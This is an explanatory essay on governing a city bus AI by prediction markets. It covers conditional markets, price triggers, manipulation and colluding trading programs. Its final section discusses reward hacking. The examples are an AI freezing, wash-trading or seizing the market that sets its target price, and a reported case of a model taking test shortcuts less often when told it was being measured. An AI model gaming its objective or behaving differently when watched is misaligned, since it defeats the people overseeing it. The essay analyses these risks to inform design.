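A bus planner can also spread the cost across its many small decisions. Suppose the city has 1,000 minor route changes to consider and opens two conditional markets on each. It picks one change at random and decides it by tossing a coin, and only the market for the option that comes up counts. It decides the other 999 by price. Traders can back their bets in all 2,000 markets with the same money, because they can lose it in only one. To give them the usual average reward, the city would multiply the stakes by 2,000. Its maximum loss would then be $13.9 million, twice what it would risk by running 1,000 ordinary pairs of markets. An insurer might take on this risk for a little more than its average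 cost, since the draw is unrelated to anything else it insures.

Later work has made these markets easier to use, but they still need randomness. The payments that Chen and colleagues describe are awkward to turn into contracts, because a contract needs either a variable payout or a large deposit. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version in which people trade securities and can expect the same average payoff, although individual results may be distributed differently. In the simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), programs replace the human traders. Each program has part of the information and learns from its payments to forecast the results of actions, and a decision maker uses the combined forecasts to choose. A city might train forecasters for its bus AI this way, so that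 the random choices made in training affect simulated passengers instead of real ones.

Some actions are too harmful to include in a lottery whose result will be carried out. A city could accept a small chance of running night buses for a year, but not even a 0.1 percent chance of closing every route to the hospital. If the city rules out the closure, traders have no financial reason to forecast its effects honestly, so the AI should not treat a high price on it as a reason to reconsider.

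## When the price anticipates the AI's response

The plain December contract pays the average rating whatever the city does, so its price includes any repair that traders expect the AI to make. The AI therefore can't rely on a fall in this price to show that traders have noticed a problem.

Suppose the AI repairs the bus network whenever the contract trades below $0.60. The network is failing, and residents will give it an average rating of 0.50 if the AI leaves it alone and 0.70 if the AI repairs it. At any price below $0.60, the AI will make the repair, so the contract is worth $0.70 and traders should buy. At $0.60 or more, the AI will do nothing, so the contract is worth $0.50 and traders should sell. No price equals the contract's value, even though every trader knows what rating each choice would produce.

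If the repair raised the rating only to 0.58, $0.58 would be a consistent price, because the AI would make the repair at that price and the repair would make the contract worth $0.58. In general, let *u* be the rating without the repair, *v* the rating with it and *t* the trigger. A price of *v* is consistent if *v* < *t*, and a price of *u* is consistent if *u* ≥ *t*. A failing network has *u* < *t*, so a consistent price exists only if its rating stays below the trigger even after the repair. This makes the price a less reliable alarm as the AI gets better at fixing problems.

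If the AI's response does harm, two different prices can each be consistent with the response they trigger. Suppose a low price makes the AI switch to an emergency timetable with fewer routes. A healthy network would earn 0.65 on the normal timetable and 0.55 on the emergency one. A price of $0.65 is correct because the AI then keeps the normal timetable, and a price of $0.55 is also correct because the AI then cuts the routes. Traders who fear the emergency timetable can therefore cause it by pushing the price down. Unlike the bias in conditional prices, neither problem depends on the AI's decision revealing new information.

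### Central banks and bank bonds

Economists have studied this circularity in monetary policy. Bernanke and Woodford's *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997) considers a central bank that sets interest rates using private forecasts of inflation, including those implied by asset prices. Suppose its target is 2 percent and everyone expects it to succeed. The forecast will then be 2 percent whether or not an oil shock is on its way, so the bank can't use it to decide what interest rate the shock requires. In the model, there is usually no consistent set of expectations if the bank strictly targets the forecast, and there can easily be several if it follows a looser rule based on forecasts. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that a central bank can get useful information from private forecasts but must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast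 Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how several central banks, including the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank, project the economy's path themselves, based on how they intend to set interest rates.

The bus repair is closer to the case in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* by Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), where someone uses a share price to decide whether to step in and improve a company. The price may be middling because the chief executive is bad and the board is about to replace him, or because he is not quite bad enough to replace. There is some evidence that real prices behave this way. The paper cites a study of weaker banks in which the price of a bank's debt rose after examiners gave the bank an unexpectedly poor rating, presumably because investors expected the regulator to act.

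Banks can also issue contingent capital, which is bonds that turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble. The conversion cuts the bank's debts just when it would struggle to raise money. Some have proposed using a low share price as the trigger, because accounting figures arrive late. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that such a trigger leads to a single consistent set of prices only if nobody expects the conversion to transfer value between shareholders and bondholders. Bonds that met this condition could not penalise managers for taking excessive risks.

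Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error that invalidates Sundaresan and Wang's main theorem. In the corrected model, a single consistent price can exist when conversion penalises shareholders, a case in which Sundaresan and Wang had found several. Self-fulfilling panics like the one in the emergency-timetable example may therefore be less of a threat than they appeared. The correction does not solve the problem in the bus-repair example, where the repair raises the value of the contract.

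### Price triggers in the laboratory

The results about missing and multiple prices assume perfectly rational traders. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested how people trade, with 424 students in 34 sessions. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to buy and sell an asset with a basic value between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. Six would receive that value and four would receive 60 cents less, which gave them a reason to trade. Each trader knew how much they would receive but not which group they were in.

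A conversion was the right decision if the basic value was below $5. In some rounds it added $2 to the value of the asset, like the bus repair, and in others it subtracted $2, like the emergency timetable. Davis and colleagues compared three ways of deciding:

- Under a fixed trigger, conversion followed automatically if the median price was below $5.
- Under a regulator, three other participants saw the median price and chose whether to convert, and the experimenters carried out one of their choices at random. Each earned $10 for a correct choice.
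- In the third version, the regulators and traders also saw the price of a ticket that paid $1 if conversion took place.

Without conversions, median prices were on average 14 to 28 cents away from the basic value, depending on its range. With a fixed trigger, the errors were much larger, averaging $1.63 when conversion added $2 and the basic value was between $4.40 and $4.99. An asset with a basic value of $4.80 would be worth $6.80 after conversion, so the traders as a group wanted the price to stay below $5. But each of them could profit by paying more than $5, and when enough of them did, the conversion didn't happen.

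The table gives the share of wrong decisions when the basic value was just below or just above $5.

| | Conversion adds $2, value $4.40–4.99 | Conversion adds $2, value $5.00–5.59 | Conversion subtracts $2, value $4.40–4.99 | Conversion subtracts $2, value $5.00–5.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58% | 8% | 0% | 67% |
| Regulator | 34% | 50% | 7% | 45% |
| Regulator with ticket price | 8% | 50% | 11% | 39% |

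The fixed trigger failed roughly where the theory predicted, by missing helpful conversions below $5 and causing harmful ones above it. Regulators' mistakes were more spread out. They also did badly when conversion subtracted $2, even though, in theory, a rational regulator could then work out the basic value from the price. Many seem to have converted whenever the price was below $5.

The design probably made close calls harder. When the basic value was within 60 cents of $5, some traders could not tell from their own figure whether conversion was the right decision. Mistakes were much less common farther from $5. Under the fixed trigger, for example, 17 percent of decisions were wrong when conversion added $2 and the basic value was between $3.00 and $4.39, even though no consistent price exists in that range either. Davis and colleagues also point out that ignoring prices altogether might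 be far worse, though they did not test this.

### Giving the AI its own information

Instead of following a trigger mechanically, the AI could try to work out from the price how the network would do without a repair, and step in only if the answer is below 0.60. Suppose a repair always adds 0.20. A price of $0.65 could then mean a network that needs no repair, or a network at 0.45 that traders expect the AI to fix. The AI can't tell from the price alone which is true.

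A rough inspection can tell the AI whether the unrepaired rating is 0.45 or 0.65. Suppose the AI's inspectors estimate that rating and are never wrong by more than 0.08. If they report 0.50, the true figure is between 0.42 and 0.58, which rules out 0.65 and leaves 0.45. The inspection alone could not have established the exact figure. If the inspectors could be wrong by up to 0.12, a report of 0.55 would fit both possibilities. Bond and colleagues prove that the decision-maker can choose correctly in every case only if the largest possible error is less than half the effect of the action, here 0.10. With much worse information, their model has no consistent prices. They interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which market makers stop quoting prices because they would lose money. The city's automated market maker cannot stop, so the city would pay for its losses.

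When the inspection only just meets this standard, good decisions are possible but not guaranteed. Suppose traders expect the AI to repair some networks that are slightly too healthy to need it. The prices of those networks rise to match the prices of slightly worse ones. The AI then has to distinguish between networks that are closer in health, and its inspection may not be accurate enough, so it makes some of the unnecessary repairs that traders expected. Bond and colleagues show that a decision-maker who reads share prices can make this error, while one who reads debt prices may intervene too little. Reading both prices rules out these errors, as does publishing the inspection before trading. Neither helps if the inspection is too inaccurate, and a depot manager who expects the report to be published may show the inspectors less.

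All this assumes that traders know the state of the network perfectly and that the inspectors' error has a firm limit. People may also use an inspection badly. In a later experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) gave some regulators their own signal of the asset's value. When conversion lowered the value, regulators made fewer mistakes than a fixed trigger, especially if they had this signal. When conversion raised the value, as a bus repair would, the fixed trigger still produced fewer mistakes, even when regulators were allowed to delay. An AI might reason about prices better than the students in the experiment did, but the city would have to test this before relying on it.

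An AI that learns from the price can also discourage traders from finding anything out. Suppose a mechanic discovers that the network is failing while the contract trades at $0.62. If she sells and the rating turns out to be 0.50, she makes 12 cents per contract. But if her sales alert the AI and it repairs the network, the rating rises to 0.70 and she loses 8 cents, so she would do better to keep quiet. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) finds that a government that acts on prices may weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. The published version, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, concludes that a government should limit transparency in some respects, so the advice to publish everything the AI knows has exceptions.

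### Contracts on the repair

The city could instead open a second market, in a ticket that pays $1 if the AI repairs the network. If the December contract costs *P* and the ticket costs *Q*, the rating that traders expect without a repair is

*u* = *P* − 0.20*Q*

If the contract trades at $0.65 and the ticket at $0.95, *u* is 0.46 and the AI should make the repair. If the contract price is the same but the ticket trades at $0.05, *u* is 0.64 and the AI should not make the repair. Bond and colleagues prove that a market of this kind leads to the right decision however poor the decision-maker's own information is. The market requires an action that everybody can observe and verify, so the city would have to specify in advance whether repairing half the depots counts as making the repair.

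The experiment by Davis and colleagues gives reason for caution about relying on this proof. The ticket greatly reduced mistakes when conversion was helpful and clearly needed. But when conversion added $2 and the basic value was just above $5, tickets cost 52 cents on average, and regulators were still wrong half the time. The two prices were also inconsistent. A 52 percent chance of gaining $2 should have added $1.04 to the asset's price, but the average price was only 37 cents above the basic value. A regulator who applied the formula to these averages would have underestimated the basic value by 67 cents, enough to make any asset in that range appear to need conversion.

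A conditional market can estimate what will happen if the AI does not make the repair, by refunding traders if it does. The expected repair then no longer affects what the contract is worth, so the price for the failing network can stay at $0.50 even if traders expect the AI to repair it. The pair of markets on night buses avoids the circularity in the same way, because each price is conditional on a particular decision.

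If this contract trades at $0.62, the AI will leave the network alone and the rating will be 0.50, so traders can profit by selling. Their sales push the price below $0.60, and the AI then makes the repair and everyone gets a refund. Nobody has a reason to push the price further, so the AI learns that the network needs repair but not how badly. A false low price can also persist, because refunds protect the traders behind it from losses, as they protected the tenth resident's bet against the night buses. The lottery described in the previous section would restore the incentive for accuracy, but only if the AI sometimes left a failing network unrepaired. Doing so 2 percent of the time would lower the average rating by just 0.004, which might be tolerable for a minor fault like worn seats but not for a dangerous one like worn brakes.

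### Replacing the trigger with a gradual response

The original problem had no solution partly because the AI switched abruptly from a full repair to none. Suppose it instead makes a full repair at $0.55, none at $0.65, and a proportionate share in between. At a price of *p*, it does a fraction (0.65 − *p*)/0.10 of the work, and the full job adds 0.20. The consistent price satisfies

*p* = *u* + 0.20 × (0.65 − *p*)/0.10

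which gives *p* = (*u* + 1.30)/3. For the failing network, with *u* = 0.50, the price is $0.60. The AI does half the repair, and the rating is 0.60 as traders expected.

The price is informative again but less sensitive, falling by one cent for every three cents that the network deteriorates. If the AI confined its whole response to prices between $0.59 and $0.61, the price would fall by only one cent for every eleven cents of deterioration. An accidental one-cent movement, which a thin market could easily produce, would then look like a large change in the network and alter the amount of repair by half the full job.

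The AI also has to stick to the half repair. From a price of $0.60 it can calculate that the network is at 0.50 and that a full repair would bring it to 0.70. If it acts on this calculation, traders will anticipate the full repair and the original problem will return. Bond and colleagues show that even with a binding promise to follow the price, an AI whose repair adds 0.20 must depart from its preferred decision over a range of network conditions at least 0.20 wide. Some responses can't be gradual anyway. Bond and colleagues cite work showing that a fixed cost, such as closing a depot before any repair can begin, makes the price ambiguous again even when the size of the repair can vary.

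The economist Scott Sumner has proposed steering monetary policy by how much people trade at a fixed price, rather than by a moving price. The central bank would set a target for national income in money terms and offer to buy or sell futures contracts on that income at a price equal to the target. Traders who expected income to overshoot would buy contracts, which would automatically tighten monetary policy. Traders who expected it to fall short would sell, which would loosen policy.

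For the buses, the city could offer to trade the December contract at $0.60 and have the AI do enough repair work to raise the rating by 0.01 for every 1,000 contracts that traders sell to the city. If the rating started at 0.50, traders would sell 10,000 contracts. The rating would then reach 0.60, and nobody would have a reason to trade further.

Critics doubt that such a market would attract enough trading, because traders can earn money only to the extent that the policy misses its target. If those 10,000 sales bring the rating to exactly 0.60, every seller breaks even, including anyone who paid for a survey to find out that the network was failing. If traders sell only 5,000, the rating is 0.55 and they make $250 in total. Sumner's supporters can reply that an absence of trades means nobody sees a mistake worth correcting, but it could equally mean that nobody has looked. Critics also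 worry about people who trade for insurance. The café owner would set off repairs by selling even if she expected the buses to run perfectly.

The scheme also suits a central bank better than a bus planner. A central bank wants national income to be neither above nor below its target, whereas residents would always prefer a higher rating. If the city fixes the price at $0.60, the AI will stop at half a repair. If the network later improves to 0.65 by itself, traders will buy contracts, and the AI will have to either make the service worse or ignore the traders.

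## Protecting the price from traders who want to distort it

Most of the traders discussed so far have wanted to profit from a good forecast, but an AI that acts on prices also gives people reasons to want a bad one. Suppose a manufacturer will earn $400,000 from new vehicles if the city adopts night buses. Because the bus AI follows the price of the adoption contract, the manufacturer can buy contracts until the AI orders the buses. If nobody acted on the price, the manufacturer would have no reason to care about it.

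The manufacturer could also try to change the outcome, for instance by handing out free tickets in the week when residents fill in the December form, or corrupt settlement by bribing the people who count the forms. Traders who expected it to do either would pay more for the adoption contract, so the price would rise even if the manufacturer never traded.

Manipulation becomes more tempting as the AI gains power, because the reward for moving a price depends on what the AI controls, while the cost depends only on the market. At b = $10,000, pushing the price from 0.62 to 0.72 costs an average of $233. To raise that average to $400,000, the city would need a b of about $17 million and would risk losing nearly $12 million. Influence over an AI that set a national transport budget would be worth far more to a manipulator than influence over one order of buses.

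Extra liquidity also makes it more profitable to change the outcome. Suppose a group of mechanics could cause enough breakdowns to lower the rating from 0.62 to 0.52. If they bet on the fall first, they would make about $207 with b = $10,000 and about $20,700 with b = $1 million. The city therefore can't protect itself just by spending more on the market maker.

### How a manipulator can make a price more accurate

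Hanson has long argued that manipulators do little harm on average and may even help. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts a model by the economist Albert Kyle in which one trader knows what the contract is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total order. The paper adds a manipulator who wants the price near a target of his own. The other traders know he exists but are unsure of his target.

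If everyone expects a manipulator to buy 5,000 contracts, the market maker can subtract 5,000 from the total order before setting the price, so the expected buying doesn't move the price. Only the unpredictable part of his buying has any effect, and it works like the café owner's insurance. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* calls manipulators "in essence noise traders" for this reason.

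Kyle's model shows why more noise can help. Suppose an informed trader knows that the rating will be *v* when the market expects *p*₀, and each contract she buys raises the price by λ. If she buys *x* contracts, she makes

*x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)

which is greatest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2λ). Her purchase then moves the price halfway to *v*. The market maker sets each price at the rating it expects given the total order. This makes λ equal to *s*/(2*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the rating and *n* is that of uninformed trading. Her average profit is therefore *sn*/2.

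If *s* is 0.05 and *n* is 10,000 contracts, she can expect to make $250, so she won't pay $500 for a survey. If manipulators raise *n* to 30,000, she can expect $750 and the survey is worth buying. She also trades three times as much, so despite the extra noise, the price is no less accurate than it would have been in a quieter market with the same survey.

The argument holds only if informed traders have enough money and are willing to risk it. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), explicitly assumed that traders don't mind risk. Someone must also adjust for the manipulator's effect on the price. The city's automated market maker follows a formula that makes no such adjustment, so other traders would have to push the price back.

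Even when all this holds, the manipulator sometimes succeeds. Traders may underestimate how badly he wants to move the price, though Hanson argues that they will overestimate it equally often. That is reassuring to someone who cares about average accuracy over hundreds of markets, but less so for an AI deciding whether to close the only route to a hospital, because an opposite error in another market won't reopen the route.

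### When ignorant traders can profit by selling

In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator loses money because his trades don't change what the contract is worth. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, study a company that looks at its own share price before deciding whether to invest, and in that case manipulation can be profitable.

Suppose a bus company is considering a new depot. If demand is high, the depot will add $40 to the value of each share, and if demand is low, it will subtract $20. Both are equally likely, so the depot adds $10 on average, and the company will build it unless it learns something discouraging. A speculator has a 60 percent chance of knowing whether demand will be high or low. She sells when she knows it will be low, and suppose she also sells when she knows nothing.

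The company can't tell whether she is selling because she has bad news or selling in ignorance. There is a 30 percent chance that she has bad news and a 40 percent chance that she is ignorant, in which case demand is as likely to be high as low. Given that she is selling, the chance of high demand is 0.2/0.7, or about 29 percent. The depot now seems to lose $2.86 a share, so the company cancels it.

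She profits by selling short, which means selling borrowed shares that she must buy back later. If somebody else buys at the same moment as her first sale, the two orders offset each other, and the price still reflects the chance that the depot will be profitable. Her next sale drives the price down, the company cancels the depot, and she buys back the shares for less. The first price is also too high because it includes the chance that the company might learn something useful from trading, and she knows that she has no useful information.

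Goldstein and Guembel prove that an equilibrium with this kind of selling exists whenever the chance that the speculator is informed exceeds twice the investment's average gain divided by its gain in the good case. Here that is 2 × 10/40, or 50 percent. The trick therefore works best when the market price is usually informative. Buying never works, because an uninformed buyer who tricks the company into a bad investment lowers the value of her own shares. And if the company already knows the state of demand and ignores the price, uninformed selling isn't profitable. Goldstein and Guembel still find that share prices improve investment on balance, since otherwise companies would stop using them.

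The plain December contract has the same weakness. If the AI drops a promising new route whenever the price falls, a trader who knows nothing can bet on a low rating, keep selling until the AI drops the route, and collect in December when disappointed residents give a low rating. The AI can make this harder by demanding stronger evidence before it abandons a plan that its own information supports. Goldstein and Guembel suggest that their result gives some reason to restrict short sales. In a prediction market, however, a trader who thinks the price is too high usually has no contracts to sell, so the same restriction would stop a driver with real bad news from trading on it.

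Conditional contracts change both arguments, because a manipulator who gets the AI to reject night buses also gets a refund. He can't profit from the damage as the short seller does, but he also loses nothing to informed traders. In Hanson and Oprea's model, those losses attract informed traders to the market. If the AI chose its action by lottery, the manipulator would lose money on average, which would restore some of the informed traders' incentive.

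### What happens when somebody pushes a price

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) write in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that politicians have often bet on themselves, hoping to look like winners. Economists have studied suspected manipulation in markets on early twentieth-century American elections, the 1999 Berlin state election and the 2012 US presidential election (the last by Rothschild and Sethi). It is hard to tell whether the manipulation worked, because nobody knows what the price would have been without it. It is also hard to tell at the time why someone has placed a large bet, because the price rises in the same way whether the buyer wants to help a candidate or expects him to win. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that a mysterious $30 million wave of bets on Donald Trump had moved a popular prediction market.

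Experimenters avoid the first problem by placing the bets themselves. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, bet $500 or $1,000 on horses at racetracks and cancelled the bets before the race. He compared each horse with another in the same race that had similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Some bettors seem to have treated his bets as information about the horse, while others seem to have bet against them. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf later made 15 bets on two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election, and prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

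Laboratory results conflict. An experiment that Hanson ran with Oprea and David Porter, published in 2006, supported his view that manipulators don't make prices less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave manipulators favourable conditions, including plenty of money. These manipulators stopped the market from gathering traders' information and misled people who used its prices to make forecasts. The bus AI has to plan for opponents of this kind, because anyone with $400,000 at stake has reason to keep trying.

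Rasooly and Rozzi ran the largest field experiment on price manipulation in prediction markets. They randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in the first group, pushed it down by five in the second, and left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60. The pushes initially opened a gap of 10 points between the first two groups, which was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Manifold's prices are generally well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that a market's prices are hard to manipulate.

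On this evidence, waiting is a weak defence. A week after a typical push, half of the 7.5-point gap would remain, and those 3.75 points are more than the three-cent difference between the two night-bus prices.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence partly by what traders learn from the price. In their model, a trader who sees a price *p* changes her belief from π to

*kp* + (1 − *k*)π

where *k* is how far she trusts the market. If she believed 0.62, sees 0.67 and has a *k* of 0.4, she now believes 0.64, and she will push the price back less than she would have done before. If every trader had a *k* of 1, nobody would push it back at all. An independent forecast should help, since traders then have something else to go on. The experiment gives some support to this, as the table of how much of the push other traders had undone after a week shows.

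| Feature of the market | Markets with the feature, or more of it | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5 percent level, and these features weren't randomly assigned. Still, the city could publish its own forecast beside the market price at little cost.

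These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the push. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move, which was worth $2 when donated to charity. They repeated the experiment with four-point pushes in 110 markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars. Each push cost an average of $15.72, and prices in the two groups still differed six days later. The gap seemed to close faster than in the first experiment, but the two experiments gave similar results among markets with recent trading.

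It is unknown whether the findings hold in markets worth millions. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price change caused by an expensive bet might last longer there, because fewer traders could afford to reverse it and more would think it reflected new information. The two researchers also placed only one bet in each market, whereas a real manipulator could bet repeatedly.

### Paying people to cause unlikely events

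Suppose the city opens a contract that pays $1 if the main bus depot burns down this year, to help the bus AI decide how much to spend on fire safety. The contract trades at one cent. An arsonist could buy 10,000 contracts for $100, burn down the depot, and collect $10,000. A guard who can prevent the fire would bet the other way, paying 99 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the depot doesn't burn down, and earn about 1 percent.

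Alignment researchers have raised this as a general problem with governing by prediction markets, because causing an unlikely disaster is usually easier than causing an unlikely success. The automatic market maker limits the arsonist's reward by raising the price as she buys. From an opening price of *p*₀, she can make at most b ln(1/*p*₀), which is $46,052 if *p*₀ is 0.01 and b is $10,000. The guard can make at most $101 in the same market. If b were $1 million, the arsonist could make up to $4.6 million.

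One proposed remedy requires anyone who bets on the unlikely side to put down a deposit, which they get back whatever happens. A second keeps the deposit and adds a loan for people who bet on the likely side.

| | Ordinary contract | Deposit | Deposit and loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsonist pays | $0.01 | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Arsonist receives after a fire | $1.00 | $1.98 | $1.98 |
| Arsonist's return | 9,900% | 100% | 100% |
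| Guard pays | $0.99 | $0.99 | $0.01 |
| Guard receives if there is no fire | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.02 |
| Guard's return | 1% | 1% | 100% |

The deposit makes raising the chance of a fire by one point as profitable as lowering it by one point. The second rule exists because the deposit doesn't make the two directions equally profitable for someone who can make the fire certain. Under this rule, the guard pays one cent now and owes another 98 cents if the depot burns.

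Under both rules, though, the arsonist still gains 99 cents per contract and the guard one cent. The rules only limit how many contracts a given sum will buy, so $100 gets the arsonist 101 contracts instead of 10,000. She can still buy the full 10,000 if she has $9,900, or can borrow the deposit from someone who knows she will get it back. Lenders would be more cautious, because her deposit has to cover the guards' debts if they can't pay. But an honest inspector who bets that the wiring is dangerous faces the same costs and risks, so both rules discourage warnings as much as arson.

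It seems safer not to offer such contracts. The Policy Analysis Market, a planned American market in geopolitical forecasts, was cancelled in 2003 partly because of fears that terrorists would trade in it to hide their real targets. As Rasooly and Rozzi point out, the market would not have let anyone bet on where or when an attack would happen. The December rating is harder to exploit because it averages over many people and a whole year. If a depot fire lowered it by 0.05, a trader with 10,000 contracts on a low rating would make $500. The AI would have to get its estimate of fire risk from inspectors instead, who can be paid without profiting from a fire.

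Tampering with the count may be easier than changing how residents' year actually goes. Suppose 100,000 residents return the form and give an average rating of 0.62. If a clerk throws away 5,000 forms with a rating of 0, the average rises to about 0.653, and a friend who holds 100,000 contracts gains about $3,260. Taking the median of several agencies' figures wouldn't reveal this if they all counted the same remaining forms, so each agency would need to collect its own sample. The city could also cap each person's holdings and bar the people who run the poll from trading, but it would then have to check who owns every account.

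### Trading programs that learn to hold back

A price can also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to distort it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which trading programs learned to withhold information. In the main simulations, two programs were given an asset's value and traded it repeatedly. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation and updates it after every trade. The programs couldn't communicate and had access only to the current value and the previous period's price and value.

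In the standard theory of such a market, traders can earn more by colluding. Suppose the December contract trades at 0.62, two traders know that the rating will be 0.50, and each contract sold lowers the price by λ. If they compete, each sells 0.12/(3λ) contracts and the price falls to 0.54. If they collude, each sells 0.12/(4λ) and the price falls only to 0.56. Each then earns 12.5 percent more than by competing, and the bus AI gets a less accurate price.

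In a market with little noise and many investors who ignore information about value, the programs got about three-quarters of the way from competition to a cartel, with profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. They had learned to punish each other. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, both traded aggressively in the next, which cost them both money, and then both returned to trading less aggressively. When the programs could no longer see the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

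In noisy markets the programs traded cautiously for a different reason. An aggressive trade sometimes coincided with a burst of uninformed trading that made it very costly. The program then rated that trade as bad and stopped making it, so it never learned that the trade was good on average. When a trade did well by luck, the program kept making it, and further experience corrected the overestimate. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity," and adding noise to an already noisy market made it worse. This counts against Hanson and Oprea's argument that a manipulator's noise encourages informed traders to trade more.

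Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. The programs were much simpler than the AI forecasters that now trade on Kalshi, and all used the same algorithm with the same settings. When the programs updated their tables slowly enough, they did learn to trade aggressively despite the noise. The programs held back more easily when they were similar, though they didn't have to be, which is a concern for a city whose AI traders rely on a few underlying models.

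Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that programs with no agreement and no intent can't collude, and counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in the Wharton paper. He has a point about the word, which matters to regulators because competition law traditionally looks for an agreement or communication. But the programs' behavior gives the bus AI a worse forecast whether or not it counts as collusion. Attracting a larger number of informed traders should help where noise is low, since in those simulations the extra profit shrank as the number of programs grew from four to nine. The other change that worked was hiding the previous price, but a city that needs its prices to be public can't do this.

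## Keeping the AI from moving its own target

The bus AI may have a stronger reason than any trader to distort the price, because the price is its objective. Someone on an alignment forum suggested that choosing the right price could limit what an AI destroys. An AI told to make paperclips might turn the universe into paperclips. If its designers instead told it to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy, it would have to keep that economy going, so it couldn't kill everyone.

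A critic asked how the AI would determine the price of a paperclip. If it used the last sale price, it could keep that price at one cent forever by preventing any further sales, for example by killing everyone. It could also take over the market and set the price itself. The proposer replied that the instruction could require an active market. The critic answered that the AI could create programs that sold paperclips back and forth at one cent, which is known as wash trading.

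Similar tricks would work in the bus example. An AI told to keep the December contract above $0.60 could pay traders to stay away while the price was $0.62, or have its own programs trade the contract at that price all day.

The proposer's broader answer was to tell the AI that it must never take complete control of its own reward system. This is simpler to explain than why monopoly is bad, and it also covers frozen prices and wash trading. It might even cover tricks nobody has thought of yet, if the AI can tell a surprising solution from one that nobody could have meant to ask for. Today's language models can probably do this in many cases. But AI agents in 2026 have still pursued high scores in ways they seem to know are improper. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one test, but in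 only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the test measured behaviour. The post calls this work very tentative.

The rule also doesn't cover partial control, which is the more likely problem. Suppose the AI can raise the December contract from $0.62 to $0.67 by repairing buses, by sending residents cheerful messages just before they fill in the form, or by having programs buy contracts. None of these gives it complete control. The city wants the bus repairs, but a ban on all influence over the price would stop them too. The designer therefore has to specify which ways of raising the price are acceptable, which means going back to a list instead of a general rule.

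### Why the highest price can be the worst guide

Goodhart's law can cause trouble even if the AI never tampers with anything. Suppose the AI has many possible timetables and a conditional price for each. Let *V* be how much better a timetable would really make the December rating than an average timetable would, and let *P* be how far its price is above the average price. The price contains an error *E*, so

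*P* = *V* + *E*

If *V* and *E* are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the best estimate of *V* is a fixed fraction of *P*. That fraction is the covariance of *V* and *P* divided by the variance of *P*. Since the error has nothing to do with the true value, the covariance is just var(*V*), which gives

E[*V* | *P*] = *P* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*))

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.01. A timetable priced four cents above average should then raise the rating by 0.02. If the AI takes the highest-priced of 1,000 independent timetables, the price will be about 4.6 cents above average and the true gain about 0.023. With a million timetables, the price will be about 6.9 cents above average and the gain about 0.034. The expected gain is always half of what the price implies, but it still grows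 as the AI searches more timetables.

This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. For example, an error of *e* cents might have probability density 2/(π(1 + *e*²)²). The standard deviation is still one cent, but the density of large errors falls only with the fourth power of their size. The table compares the expected gain in the rating under the two kinds of error.

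| Price above average | Expected gain, normal errors | Expected gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| $0.04 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| $0.06 | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| $0.10 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| $0.20 | 0.100 | 0.002 |

A timetable priced 20 cents above average is almost certainly mispriced, and its true value is probably about average. True values are normally distributed, so a timetable that good is practically impossible, while a 20-cent pricing error is only rare. As the price rises further, the expected gain over an average timetable approaches zero, so an AI that searched hard enough for the highest price would do hardly better than one that picked a timetable at random.

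An AI that can affect its own price is likely to face errors like these. Traders may misjudge most timetables by a cent or so, but a plan that includes wash trading or losing some of the December forms could move the price by 20 cents. A more capable AI will find more of these plans. The city could forbid any plan priced more than about four cents above average, which in this example would do better than always choosing the highest-priced plan. But to set the limit, the city would need to know how often large errors occur, and it will have seen very few of them.

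### Training an AI to win sales

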